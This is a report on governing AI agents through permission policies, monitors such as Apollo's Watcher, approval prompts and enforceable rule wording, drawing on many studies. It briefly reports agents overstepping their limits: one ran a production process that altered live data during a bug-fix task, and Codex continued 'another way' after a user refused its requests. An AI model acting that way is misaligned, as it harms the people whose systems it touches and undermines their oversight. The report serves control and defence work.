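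The machine's list of approved packages is an example of what Apollo calls organisational boundaries. These are facts about the company, such as which code repositories are public and which systems are live rather than for testing. The customer writes them down once and the models take them into account. For example, it is routine for an agent to copy the shop's pricing code to a private repository, but copying it to a public one is a leak. The models are already instructed to treat moving data to a less trusted place as serious, so the shop only has to say which places are less trusted.

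This could help organisations with the difficulty described in the previous section. People who cannot define "sensitive" may still know which of their repositories anyone can read. But someone has to keep the list up to date. If a developer makes a private repository public and nobody changes the list, Watcher's models will keep treating it as private.

### What Apollo's figures measure

Apollo, which sells the product, measured all of these figures itself. To test detection, its researchers inserted failures of a chosen severity into real coding sessions, which gave them 1,965 tool calls from 900 sessions. With the default settings, Watcher caught 92.9% of the cases with a severity of 8 to 10, and every case it missed had a severity of 8. It blocked none of the harmless actions (severity 1 to 3).

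These are good results, but they probably overstate the product's performance somewhat. Apollo adjusted the models, instructions and thresholds to do well on its own evaluations, so new kinds of failure may be harder to catch. AI models also produced most of the severity labels, although Apollo compared their labels with more than 100 that a researcher had assigned by hand. And the headline percentages leave out severities 4 to 7, where a strict customer and a permissive one would disagree.

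The meaning of a threshold also depends on which model does the scoring. In the calibration study, Apollo had 16 models score whole sessions. In one session, an agent asked to fix a bug and write tests also ran a full production process, which changed live data in ways that were hard to reverse. Apollo's reference score was 8. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave it 2, Claude Opus 4.8 gave it 5 and GPT-5.5 gave it 7. A customer with a threshold of 6 would have stopped that agent if GPT-5.5 was the judge, but not if either Claude model was.

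Watcher lets customers supply their own models, so they can change their policy in this way without adjusting the threshold. Even Apollo's own cheaper configuration uses Sonnet 4.6 for the final decision, although the study recommended against using that model as the only judge of a session. But judging one action may be easier than judging a whole session, and the cheaper configuration still caught 88.4% of the high-severity cases.

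### Hard limits and local adjustments

One preset rarely suits a whole company. Starting a new software container may be dangerous on a live system but normal on a test machine. Many products therefore have layers of policy. The security team sets limits for everyone, and other teams adjust the rest.

Apollo Research's *Watcher* documentation for technical teams describes three layers of settings. Apollo's defaults are at the bottom, the customer's administrators can override them, and individual developers can set their own preferences. An administrator can leave a setting open to change, lock it, or lock the existing entries but let developers add more. A sample file locks the thresholds for running commands, so that a score of 4 alerts a person and a score of 8 leads to a refusal, but lets developers add command rules.

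That last combination may be less strict than it looks. Command rules run before either model scores anything, and a rule can approve an action outright. Unless the software accepts only additions that make the policy stricter, a developer tired of questions could add a rule that approves every package installation, and those commands would never be checked against the locked thresholds.

Products differ in how they resolve such conflicts. OpenCode applies the last rule that matches and reads the user's settings after the defaults, so a user can allow what the defaults forbid. AWS uses a safer arrangement for people and programs in its cloud. Its organisation-wide policies limit the permissions a team can grant but grant none themselves, so the team must still grant permissions within that limit. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) recommends something similar for the software around an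 agent, which should check prohibitions first and let no later layer turn a refusal into permission. The paper also recommends testing for failures such as an old "always allow" overriding a newer prohibition. This is evidently hard to get right, since the researchers report that their own software does not yet check every prohibition first.

At the shop, the security team might forbid refunds of $500 or more. Customer service could then lower the limit to $200 for a new agent, and later restore the original limit, without asking anyone. To allow a $600 refund, it would have to persuade the security team.

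### The case against defaults

The main objection to presets is that people tend to keep them. *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) combined 58 datasets, covering 73,675 participants, that compared people who had to opt in with people who had to opt out. For yes-or-no choices, making an option the default raised the share of people who ended up with it by 27 percentage points on average. Across all the datasets, the effect was 0.68 standard deviations, which researchers usually consider medium-sized. The effect varied widely, though. Ten datasets showed no clear effect, and in two the default had the opposite effect.

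Defaults worked better when people saw them as a recommendation or as the status quo. A security preset is likely to be seen as both, because it comes from specialists (Apollo advertises "research-backed defaults") and may already be running when a team first looks at it.

Defaults may have a weaker effect on companies than on individuals. The research is mostly about individuals making decisions such as whether to donate their organs or join a pension plan, often quickly. *The Limits of Defaults* (White et al., 2021) reports four experiments in which defaults had a clear advantage when people decided quickly but little or none when they took longer. A security team that spends a week reviewing a preset may therefore resist it fairly well, but a small company that clicks through the installation probably won't.

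Evidence about organisations is scarcer. Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* (2026) examined thousands of its customers' cloud systems. Microsoft's Azure creates long-lived access keys for its AI services by default, and 97% of the organisations that use Azure leave this setting unchanged, although such keys are a common cause of breaches. Only 17% of organisations that use Amazon Bedrock, AWS's AI service, use its equivalent keys. The comparison is rough, because the Azure keys may exist without being used. Some of the 97% may also have considered the setting and kept it, though it seems unlikely that most did.

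A buyer who can't yet write a policy may well be better off keeping Apollo's defaults than relying on their own judgement. But vendors disagree about acceptable risk, and a buyer who keeps a vendor's defaults also accepts that vendor's view of it. OpenCode's permissive default is the opposite of the one in OpenAI's Codex, and a newer version of OpenCode's permission software denies everything by default.

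Vendors also disagree about particular actions. *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (2026) lists a product's 28 ready-made rules, each with a recommended setting of block, ask or allow. When an agent tries to download code and run it immediately, the recommended setting is ask. Apollo's documentation gives the same kind of command as an example of what to always refuse, though its own installation instructions include one for the customer to run. Both positions are defensible, since a person installing software knows where it came from and an agent may not.

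Other defaults reflect assumptions about the customer. One of the 28 rules blocks any communication outside Slack, the workplace messaging service, which would presumably soon cause problems at a company that uses Microsoft Teams. Watcher's scale gives sending money without clear authorisation as an example of a 9, which is sensible for a coding agent. But Apollo also offers a kit for connecting other kinds of agent, and if the shop used it for refunds, the agent's ordinary work might look like an emergency unless someone explained that refunds are its job. A general preset also wouldn't include the shop's rule against refunds after 90 days.

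### What happened with cloud permissions

Cloud providers have long had to decide how much their customers' staff and programs may do by default. AWS's *Security best practices in IAM* advises customers to start with managed policies, presets that AWS maintains, and then reduce permissions to the minimum each task requires. AWS warns that managed policies may allow too much because it writes them for all its customers. Elsewhere it says that custom policies are the most secure choice but take time and expertise, and that customers who use the presets must consider the risk of excess permissions.

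Cloud customers often start from their provider's preset policies but don't cut down the permissions afterwards. *IAM Your Defense Against Cloud Threats*, by Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, analysed more than 680,000 identities (users, programs and other things that can hold permissions) in 200 organisations. It found that 99% of the identities had permissions they hadn't used for at least 60 days. Most users preferred the providers' presets, which granted about 2.5 times as many permissions as policies that customers wrote themselves.

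Other audits had similar findings. Microsoft's *2024 State of Multicloud Security Risk Report* found that identities used only 2% of the permissions they held, and that half of the permissions were high-risk. Tenable's *Cloud and AI Security Risk Report 2026* found that 18% of organisations had roles with seriously excessive permissions that AWS's AI services could take on immediately.

All three companies sell security products, and an unused permission may still be necessary. A program that restores backups after a disaster may not use its permissions for years. But probably nowhere near 98% of permissions are for emergencies. Excess permissions may also matter more with agents, because an agent might search through 2,000 unused permissions for a way to finish a task, which an employee probably would not do.

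The precedent suggests that organisations that plan to tighten a preset later are unlikely to do so unless someone is responsible for doing it by a set date. AWS's advice may still be right, because customers who had to write every policy themselves might have given up and allowed everything.

### Rules learned from past behaviour

Software can do some of the tightening. AWS has a tool that examines the logs of a program's actions and drafts a policy that permits only those actions. The same method can produce a first policy for an agent.

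Abaev, Klimov and colleagues built a system of this kind, described in *AgentGuardian* (2026). It records an agent during a trial period and maps the order in which the agent uses its tools. It then groups similar inputs to each tool and turns each group into a rule. Each rule has a text pattern that new inputs must match and limits on factors such as length and time of day. Once the agent is in use, the system flags any call that breaks a rule or comes in an unfamiliar order, and can stop the agent.

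The researchers tested the system on two applications, one that researched topics and emailed a summary and one that dealt with IT problems. For each, the system learned from 60 ordinary requests, and the researchers then tried 40 new ordinary requests and 10 that were misleading or malicious. Across both applications, it caught 18 of the 20 bad requests and wrongly rejected 8 of the 80 ordinary ones, or 10%. Half of these wrong rejections involved unusually long inputs or processing times. In the others, the agent took a legitimate route that had not come up during the trial. In six other ordinary sessions, the agent's model made a mistake, such as inventing a file name, and the rules caught it.

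With only 10 examples, the rule for writing files accepted any text, but with 60 it was much narrower. Even then, a rule can contain limits that nobody chose. One rule printed in the paper allows an agent to read files only between 07:33 and 20:25, apparently because those were the earliest and latest times in the records. The researchers describe the same rule as limiting the agent to text files in two folders, one about cars and one about AI. But as printed, the pattern ends with an alternative that matches any path without spaces, so the agent could also read a text file in a folder called Payroll.

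Errors in access rules inferred from logs are easy to miss. *Generation of Human Comprehensible Access Control Policies from Audit Logs* (2026) argues that people struggle to compare such rules with what the organisation says it wants, and presents a system that writes the rules in ordinary language so that managers can read them.

A more basic flaw is that past behaviour was not necessarily approved. Abaev and colleagues assume that nothing improper happened during the trial, which is fair when researchers supply all the requests but would be risky for the shop. If the agent gave 40 late refunds in the spring because nobody had told it not to, a system that learned from those records would treat late refunds as normal. The researchers suggest excluding rare inputs or having IT staff review them, but 40 refunds are not rare, and IT staff may not know the refund policy. Excluding rare inputs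 would also remove legitimate ones, such as a product recall.

Learning access rules from logs generally works less well for rare cases. *VEPA* (2026) notes that researchers have long worried that rules based on too few examples allow too much. Older software can also propose a rule only if enough log entries fit it, so it tends to miss exceptions, such as those for contractors. As a partial remedy, Kumar, Sundaram and Sural (2026), in *Generation, Not Selection*, had a language model propose further rules based on the meaning of the names in the log. Their software then discarded any proposal that would have allowed a request the log recorded as denied.

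They tested this safeguard on two invented companies whose true rules they knew. The share of denied requests not previously given to the software that its rules would wrongly allow fell from 4.8% to 1.3% at one company and from 1.3% to 0.2% at the other. But the safeguard checks proposals against denials in the log, and the log of an agent that began with everything allowed would contain none.

*ActGov* (2026) gives logs a smaller role. A language model drafts rules from tool descriptions and successful attacks, then logs of ordinary sessions help to find rules that are too strict. An administrator must confirm the rules before they take effect. This seems a better use of logs, which are good evidence of what a rule would interrupt but not of what the organisation wants to permit.

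### Choosing a start

Denying every action by default suits an agent with few tools and expensive mistakes, as long as someone can add a missing permit within hours. It suits the shop's refund agent because the agent's tools are easy to list, a wrong refund costs money, and customers who are wrongly refused can still write to staff.

Allowing everything makes sense only where the agent can't do lasting damage, for example on a disposable machine with copied data and no way to send anything out. Deleting the machine on a date set in advance keeps the trial from turning into ordinary use.

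A preset is the best starting point for an agent that does much the same work in every organisation, as coding agents do, because the vendor has probably seen more failures than any single customer. Apollo, for example, says it has analysed tens of thousands of coding sessions. A preset also suits a buyer whose staff could not agree on the cases in the previous section, because it gives some protection against leaks and deletions while they work out the rest. The buyer should still read the settings, fill in the local facts and name someone to review them in, say, three months.

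Learning from logs requires an agent that has done the same kind of work for some time, and someone who knows the business well enough to recognise which of the agent's habits were mistakes. A new agent has no logs, so the shop could start its refund agent with everything denied and review the records after a few months. If the agent has never used a permit, the compliance officer can ask whether anyone still needs it.

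## Deciding in advance what to allow, ask about or forbid

When an agent proposes an action, the software applies the policy's rules and either allows the action, refuses it, or asks a person whether to allow it. Products usually call these results allow, never (or deny) and ask. A standing rule fixes one of them for a whole class of actions. The shop's draft policy allows ordinary refunds, never allows late ones, and asks a person when a customer says that staff promised a refund.

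Whoever writes an "allow" or "never" rule has to imagine the cases it will cover and accept that it will get a few of them wrong. An "ask" rule has the advantage of postponing the decision until the amount, recipient and circumstances are known. But the decision then depends on how carefully a busy person reads a message. In a company, that person is often not the one who wrote the rule. If the compliance officer writes "ask" for all late refunds, the clerk who answers the prompts in effect sets the policy on those refunds.

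### Three ways of giving permission

The most direct evidence on this choice comes from Yan's experiment. In August 2026, 113 American adults from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day's tasks, which took about 11 minutes. The assistant sorted an inbox, arranged a trip to the airport and tidied up the travel plans. The task required 11 of its 18 actions, such as booking a $35 ride. The other seven, which Yan calls overreach, went beyond the task. The assistant tried to buy travel insurance and a lounge pass, permanently delete an old timesheet, read bank transactions and private messages, announce the trip publicly, and phone the airport to confirm the flight.

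One group approved or denied every action. For a second group, a model reviewed the actions first. It let eight run and referred ten to the participant, including all seven cases of overreach. The third group set four standing rules before the day began, one each for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and accessing private information. Five actions, such as looking up the travel time, fell into none of these categories and ran automatically.

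| | Approved every action | Model reviewed first | Set own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Permission prompts per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Time spent on permissions | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |
| Overreach prompts approved | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

After statistical adjustment, people with their own rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than those who approved every action, and 14.5 points less than those with a model reviewer. Only the first difference remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. All three groups allowed nearly all of the required actions.

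The 35 people in the third group wrote 140 rules, of which 114 were "ask", 16 were "never" and 10 were "allow". Each person faced seven overreach actions, 245 in total. The "never" rules blocked 31 of these and the "allow" rules let 15 run. The other 199 triggered a prompt, and people approved 133 and refused 66. In all, 148 actions ran and 97 did not. People had explicitly approved 133 of the 148 that ran, or about 90%.

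The rules therefore did little harm. If the third group had approved each kind of action at the first group's rate, about 81 of the 199 actions it was asked about would have run, instead of 133. It would then have blocked about 61% of overreach, much the same as the first group.

It is unclear why they said yes so much more often. Those most opposed to an action would have chosen "never" and not seen the prompt, which raises the approval rate among the rest but can't explain the overall result, which counts all 245 actions. Tiredness is an unlikely cause, since they saw fewer prompts than the first group and spent slightly longer on each, about nine seconds compared with eight. Perhaps people who had just set rules assumed that any action they were still asked about was more or less acceptable, but Yan did not ask for their reasons.

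One of the seven actions, a call to confirm the user's flight, hardly counts as overreach because most people would be glad of it. All 31 participants whose rules triggered a prompt for the call approved it. Without the call, the approval rates are 61% for people with their own rules and 32% for those asked to approve every action, so the gap remains.

### Preference and commitment

Before the simulated day, participants said what they would want in two examples from each category. For spending, one example was a small fee needed to finish a task and the other was an optional extra nobody had requested. People in the rule-setting group often gave different answers to the two examples and then mostly chose "ask" for the category, which makes sense because no fixed answer fitted both. In 22 cases they gave the same firm answer twice, either "always" or "never", but they turned it into a standing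 rule in only 11 of these. In ten of the other 11, they chose "ask".

Yan describes this as a gap between preference and commitment. Someone can prefer that an assistant stay out of their bank account and still hesitate to forbid access, because a rule also covers situations they have not thought of. Every attempt to access private information during the day was overreach, so a "never" rule would have stopped all of it without blocking any legitimate request. Only 10 of the 35 participants chose that rule. The others could not have known this in advance, and it was reasonable not to forbid access entirely. But the 23 who chose "ask" then approved 32 of the 46 requests. Participants also approved 24 of the 56 overreach prompts that matched an example to which they had earlier answered "never".

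Never rules had a drawback too. They blocked 11 actions that the task required and 31 that it did not, so about a quarter of their blocks were false.

Participants in all three groups felt about equally in control. This makes sense, because someone who approves every request has still made every decision. A sense of control has some value because it shows that people had a say, but it doesn't show that the agent stayed within its task. If a company tests a permission screen by asking staff whether they feel in control, they could say yes even if the screen blocks very little.

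The experiment has clear limits. It had one author, and no real money or messages were at stake. Yan also recruited extra participants for the rule-setting group alone, so assignment was only partly random. Among the 94 valid participants who joined before that, the gap between setting rules and approving everything was somewhat larger, at 25 points, but only 16 of them had set rules. For an organisation, the more important limit is that the same person wrote the rules, answered the prompts and owned the imaginary bank account. A compliance team might commit itself in advance more readily, because writing rules is its job and it won't be there to answer the prompts.

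### Narrower rules

With only four categories, "spend money" covers both a bus ticket and a car. People might settle more in advance if the rules were narrower, and *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives some reason to think so. Its 205 participants decided whether an imagined assistant could share a particular piece of data with a particular tool for a particular request, such as giving a social security number to a tax program. They could say yes or no just this once, or choose always or never.

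Participants chose "always" for 34% of the items and "never" for 11%, so they settled about 45% in advance, compared with 19% of the rules in Yan's experiment. People may find it easier to commit to something specific, although the studies also differed in many other ways. Participants chose "always" more often for entertainment items (56%) than for finance items (22%).

Fixed answers were not always good. When participants wrongly believed that a tool needed some data, they agreed to share it 78% of the time. Most participants overshared more often than they undershared.

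The researchers then tried to predict people's decisions so that software could answer for them. Their program combined a language model that was given a person's earlier choices with recommendations based on similar people. It was right 85.1% of the time overall, and 94.4% of the time on the roughly one-quarter of cases where it was most confident. Its accuracy was 66.9% with no record of a person's choices, and about 11 points higher with a record of one to four requests.

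These figures make the program look slightly better than it is, because the researchers left out items that people wanted to decide case by case and tested it only on those marked "always" or "never". In the test, 69% of the decisions were "always", so a program that always said yes would have scored slightly higher than theirs did without a person's history. It would also have shared everything people wanted kept private, whereas theirs, with the full history, wrongly shared about 15% of it. Even perfect predictions would reproduce the users' own over-sharing.

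### What software practitioners rule out

People who work with agents every day seem to have firm limits. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of these, 62% said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data, 59% ruled out email and other personal information, and 56% ruled out administrator rights. Only 23% said they would never let an agent delete files, but 69% said they were less likely to agree to it. Nearly everyone was more comfortable with an agent that could only read.

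These could be turned directly into never rules, and they are much firmer than the choices in Yan's experiment. But survey answers aren't binding, and Yan's participants also sounded firmer before they had to set rules. Many of the practitioners' judgements also depended on the situation. About 82% were more willing to grant a permission in an isolated environment, and 67% were less willing if the request did not fit the task. Software can easily check whether the agent is in an isolated environment, but a rule about whether an action fits the task is much harder to write.

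Refusing an agent's request may not settle what it is allowed to do either. One interviewee refused several requests from Codex while debugging. Eventually the agent stopped asking and continued another way, and the interviewee could not tell whether this respected the refusals. The agent may have found a harmless alternative, which is often what people want. But a rule against one command does not necessarily stop an agent from getting the same result with another. Salerno and colleagues suggest that tools should let people say whether they are refusing a single action or ruling out a whole approach.

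The same study warns against inferring rules from the requests people approve. Interviewees described approving familiar requests without reading them, and approving others because they had a deadline. A program that learned from those approvals would treat them as permanent permission.

### Sorting tools by their consequences

A rule about consequences, such as "never delete anything", covers every way of producing the same result, but only if the software can identify which tools delete things. In the experiment, Yan assigned each action to a category by hand. For real tools, Yan built a program that sits between the agent and its tools. When the agent connects to a tool, a language model reads the tool's name, description and arguments and labels what the tool does, whether it handles sensitive data, and whether it affects other people, money or the physical world. The program then applies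 the user's rules whenever the agent calls the tool. If several rules match, the program applies the strictest. If the labels are uncertain, it asks the user.

This could solve one of the shop's earlier problems, where the 90-day rule covered issue_refund but not issue_store_credit. If both tools were labelled as spending money, one rule could cover them.

To test the labels, Yan chose 120 tools, deliberately including many difficult ones, and three people independently classified them. Yan used 20 to refine the instructions and tested the program on the other 100. Its labels for what a tool does exactly matched the human ones for 69% of those tools, and it identified the main action for 90%. Searching for words such as "delete" in a tool's name or description gave exact matches for only 43% of all 120.

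Yan also simulated a "never" rule for each type of action. The program failed to stop 14% of the tools it should have stopped, and stopped 4% of those it should not have. Asking a person about the uncertain cases reduced the misses only to 11%, because the model was usually confident even when it was wrong. When the model labelled ten difficult tools ten times each, it also gave five of them different action labels on different runs.

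Yan acknowledges that a 14% miss rate is too high for a rule meant to forbid something outright. But the shop has perhaps a dozen tools, and an engineer could check all their labels in an hour. Tools that do many things are a harder problem. A general database tool can look up an address or erase the customer list, but this program gives the tool one label regardless of what a particular call does.

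### Approval fatigue

If most rules tell the agent to ask, their value depends on how well people answer. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. The company's earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93% and attributed this to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Gomes and McPeak of Cursor, a rival product, also write in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that people stop reading carefully after enough repeated prompts.

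Most of what a coding agent asks to do is harmless, so a high approval rate does not by itself show that people are careless. OpenAI has a model that reviews requests that would otherwise go to a person, and it approves around 99% of them, a rate that boredom cannot explain.

Better evidence comes from an experiment that Anthropic commissioned with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic published these results to justify replacing most prompts with an automated check. The testers were working in a practice environment where nothing of their own was at risk, so they might be more careful in their own work. But they also knew that someone was evaluating them, which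 usually makes people more careful.

Independent surveys also suggest that people often approve agents' actions without close review. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers and found that 64% often did this for at least one of seven types of action, which included running destructive commands and reading files that contain passwords. The figure was still 61% among developers who carefully reviewed the code that agents wrote. It was higher among those who knew of security incidents or bad practices involving agents (70%) than among those who didn't (43%). Those who knew of such problems may use agents more, although the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used them. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 48% believed they read requests carefully, 21% approved them by default,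 and a third said they had become less careful over time.

Some permission prompts don't give even a careful reader enough information to judge the request. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of 290 user reports about agents and files, gives the example of a request to run "python3 setup.py". The command looks routine, but it runs whatever is in that file, and the prompt doesn't show the contents. In 80 of the reports, the agent's actions had been approved automatically, in some cases because users had switched the prompts off to avoid answering hundreds in a session.

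Prompts can also create standing rules by accident. Codex lets users approve a type of action for the rest of a session, and other tools offer a "don't ask again" button. People make these rules in the middle of other work, usually to get rid of an interruption. By June 2026, nearly half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing certain shell commands, according to Anthropic. Many of these rules allowed any Python program, which in practice allows almost anything. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) warns that such choices silently widen what the agent may do. An organisation that chooses "ask" because it cannot decide may therefore end up with "allow" without anyone choosing it.

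Users of Claude Code reject 39% of its plans, compared with 3% of its individual actions. Many of these rejections probably reflect users' preferences more than concerns about danger, but a plan is also easier to judge because it shows what the agent is trying to do. Similarly, developers in Wu, Wermke and colleagues' survey who inspected line-by-line changes to code were less likely to let through four of the riskier types of action.

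### When to ask

The number of prompts matters a great deal. Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it, according to Anthropic, or four hours each working day. An agent that needed permission every two minutes would prompt them 120 times a day. At nine seconds each, the time Yan's participants took, answering would take 18 minutes. That is bearable, but if the developer worked in one long session, 70 of the prompts would come after the first 50, a stage at which Anthropic's testers caught about one dangerous command in 20.

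Suppose the shop's agent receives 300 refund requests a day. In 270 of them, the purchase cost less than $500 and arrived within the last 90 days. Another 20 are too late or too large, six concern faulty goods, and in four the customer says that a clerk promised a refund. If the agent asked a clerk about all 300, glancing at each for nine seconds would take 45 minutes a day. Looking up each order for two minutes would take ten hours, so in practice the clerk would only glance. Under the draft policy, the agent pays the 270, refuses the 20 and passes the six to the guarantee team. A manager can then consider the remaining four in eight minutes, and has time to phone the clerk in question.

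Asking therefore works best for actions that are rare, hard to undo, and dependent on information the software can't access. The promised refund qualifies because only the clerk knows what was said. Permanently deleting a customer's account might qualify too, if the shop ever let the agent do it. Developers seem to want something similar. In Wu, Wermke and colleagues' survey, 65% wanted an agent to check with them before it changed critical or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted it to check when their instructions were ambiguous.

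Asking is a poor choice for anything that happens dozens of times a day. If the answer is nearly always the same, the organisation can make it a rule and have someone check a sample of the results. If the answers vary, they usually depend on a fact that a narrower rule can use, such as the amount or the recipient. Yan suggests allowing messages to people the user has approved several times and asking only about new recipients, as long as the user confirms the new rule. For actions that can be undone, Yan suggests a short countdown during which the user can cancel. The shop could hold each refund for an hour before paying it, so that staff could stop a mistake without having to approve every refund.

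An ask rule also needs someone who is available to answer, can see the relevant facts, and has the authority to refuse. If the agent works through the night and the manager arrives at nine, the rule effectively forbids the action until then. If the shop had chosen "ask" for the ten-year customer because customer service and finance could not agree, the refund would depend on which department's employee was on duty.

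## Wording a rule so that it can be enforced

Once the shop has decided what its agent may do, someone has to write those decisions in sentences that software can translate into formal rules. Where a clerk could ask what an unclear sentence means, the software will often assign it a meaning, which the policy engine then applies every time. *Executable Governance for AI* (2025), which describes one such translator, lists unclear wording about times and conditions among the recurrent causes of the translator's errors.

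AWS's *Writing policies in natural language* tells customers to state in every rule who may act, which tool they may use, and under what condition. The shop's draft policy begins, "The agent may refund a purchase of less than $500 within 90 days of delivery." "The agent" is clear enough while the shop has only one, but if it later adds one for marketing, the sentence would seem to let that agent give refunds too. "Refund" has to correspond to a tool, and the compliance officer must decide whether it includes issue_store_credit as well as issue_refund.

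The condition can refer only to facts the engine receives. The amount is one of issue_refund's arguments, but someone should check its unit. If the tool counts in cents, a limit of 500 allows only refunds of less than $5. The delivery date is harder, because issue_refund takes the order date instead, and the agent's model fills that in. An engineer could add the delivery date as an argument and require it to match the date lookup_order returned earlier in the session. In AWS's *Authoring temporal policies*, a similar rule lets a bank's agent transfer money only to an account it has looked up, so it can't invent one. The date when the customer first asked would have to come from the support system.

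With those changes, the sentence might read:

> Allow refund-agent to use issue_refund when the amount is less than $500 and the customer first asked no more than 90 days after delivery of the item. The delivery date must match the one that lookup_order returned.

### What ordinary sentences leave open

Policies written for human staff contain many gaps. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (Cao, 2026) found 17 passages with more than one defensible reading in the airline and retail policies of a widely used test of customer service agents. One passage allowed cancellation of a booking made "within the last 24 hrs", but it was unclear whether exactly 24 hours counted. Another offered compensation per passenger, but did not specify whether to pay once or twice if the airline had cancelled two flights in one reservation.

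Three models attempted each airline task four times, with the policy in their instructions. They succeeded 37% of the time on the seven tasks affected by an ambiguity and 51% of the time on the others. The test accepts only one reading as correct, so the lower score doesn't mean that the agents misread the policy. More usefully, results on the affected tasks also varied about 1.6 times as much between repeated attempts at the same task. In one attempt, GPT-5 told a customer that the policy's conditions did not let it cancel a booking. In another, it treated the same conditions as limiting only the refund.

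A policy engine would remove that inconsistency by applying one interpretation to everyone, so the writer needs to choose that interpretation first. The table shows the points that most often need attention. The first three pairs of sentences are from AWS, and the others apply its advice.

| Point to settle | Poor | Repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Who | Allow processing refunds under $500 | Allow refund-agent to process refunds under $500 |
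| Which tool | Allow users to access data | Allow users to view patient records |
| Condition | Allow transfers when the amount is reasonable | Allow transfers when the amount is less than $10,000 |
| Attempt or result | Allow a receipt after a transfer | Allow a receipt after a transfer succeeds |
| Time window | Allow a transfer if the caller recently proved their identity | Allow a transfer if the caller proved their identity within the past 30 minutes |
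| What the count is kept per | Allow no more than three transfers per hour | Allow no more than three transfers per hour from the same account |
| Threshold | Stop transfers at a total of $3,000 | Refuse a transfer that would bring the total above $3,000 |
| "And" and "or" | Allow a refund if the customer is a gold member or has a receipt and the item is unopened | Allow a refund if the item is unopened and the customer either is a gold member or has a receipt |

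In the last pair, the poor sentence might let gold members return opened items, but the repaired one does not. The wording of a threshold can matter just as much. If an agent makes transfers of $1,000 each, a rule that blocks any transfer bringing the total to $3,000 or more allows two transfers, while a rule that blocks only totals above $3,000 allows three.

A time window can be ambiguous even when it is stated as a number. AWS's rules look back from the moment of the request, whereas people often think in calendar days. Suppose a bank limits transfers to $50,000 a day. If an agent sends $50,000 at 11 p.m. and tries to send another $50,000 at 1 a.m., a calendar-day limit would allow the second transfer, but a 24-hour window would block it.

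A rule that counts events must also define what one event is. Practical Ethics' *Strict-ish liability?* describes an experiment in which 52 programmers each wrote software to enforce speed limits, using the same data from an hour-long drive. The programs issued anywhere from no tickets to a ticket for every sensor reading above the limit. The programmers had exact speeds and limits, but nobody had told them whether a minute of continuous speeding was one offence or many. The shop's $500 limit has the same gap. An agent could refund an $800 order in two calls of $400 unless the rule sets the limit per order.

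A sentence can also cover more than its writer intended. A developer might ban npm, a program that installs packages, but mean the ban to apply in only one folder. *ContextCov* (2026) describes software that turns instructions for coding agents into strict checks, which would block npm everywhere. Its designers accept such false blocks because they force people to write down the exceptions. That is reasonable when the blocks inconvenience the developer who wrote the rule, but at the shop they would inconvenience a customer, who can't edit the policy.

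### One transfer cap, two answers

The difference between an attempt and a result matters most in rules about what an agent has already done. AWS customers write these rules in Dogwood. AWS's *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* gives the example of a bank that wants to block any transfer that would bring the 12-hour total above $50,000. The bank's wording leaves unclear whether failed transfers count toward that total.

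Suppose the agent completes one transfer of $20,000, tries another that fails because the receiving bank rejects it, and then requests a third, of $15,000:

| Transfer | Result | Total if attempts count | Total if only completed transfers count |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | completed | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| $20,000 | failed | $40,000 | $20,000 |
| $15,000 | requested | $55,000, so refused | $35,000, so allowed |

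AWS's software counts attempts, which AWS considers safer for a cap. One reason is that transfers take time to complete. If the cap applied only to completed transfers, an agent could send five transfers of $20,000 at once and get them all through, because none would have finished when the engine checked the others. Counting attempts makes the engine refuse the third transfer.

The drawback is that failed transfers use up the allowance. A customer whose $30,000 transfer fails because of a mistyped account number cannot try again until 12 hours have passed, since the two attempts would add up to $60,000. A bank that finds this unacceptable can count only completed transfers, but its rule must then say that the current request counts too. The engine records a transfer's result only after the transfer has been attempted, so a literal total of completed transfers would leave out the one it is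 deciding on. In the example, that total would be $20,000, and the engine would allow a $45,000 request, which would bring the real total to $65,000.

"Attempt" isn't quite clear either. In the post about Dogwood, AWS says that attempts include calls the engine denied. But according to its documentation on temporal policies, the engine logs a "request" for each authorised call and an "error" for each denied one, and the cap adds up only requests. So if the engine had refused the second transfer, perhaps because nobody had verified the caller's identity, the total would apparently be $35,000 and the third transfer would go through.

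When one step has to come before another, the result of the first step usually matters more than the attempt. Another of the bank's rules requires a supervisor's approval for refunds above $500. If the rule required only that the agent ask, the agent could issue the refund before the supervisor answered, or even after the supervisor said no. The rule must require that the supervisor said yes to a refund of the same charge, or one approval would allow every refund for the next half hour. The writer should also say whether the agent can use an approval more than once.

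### Statements that cannot become rules

AWS describes four kinds of sentence that make sense in a policy document but give a policy engine nothing to enforce. Its software tries to set these aside before translating the rest, because translating them might produce a rule that passes every technical check but enforces the wrong thing.

AWS's *Create your Automated Reasoning policy*, which covers a related product, advises that each rule state a condition and an outcome. A standard of conduct, such as acting in the customer's best financial interest, has no condition that a program can test. AWS recommends putting such standards in the agent's instructions, training and evaluations. A company can also have a judge model apply them.

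Other statements require an action. AWS's example is an instruction to remove social security numbers from a dispute description before storing it. A policy engine can only allow or deny a call, so another part of the system has to edit the text. The engine can often enforce a related rule, in this case refusing any description that contains such a number.

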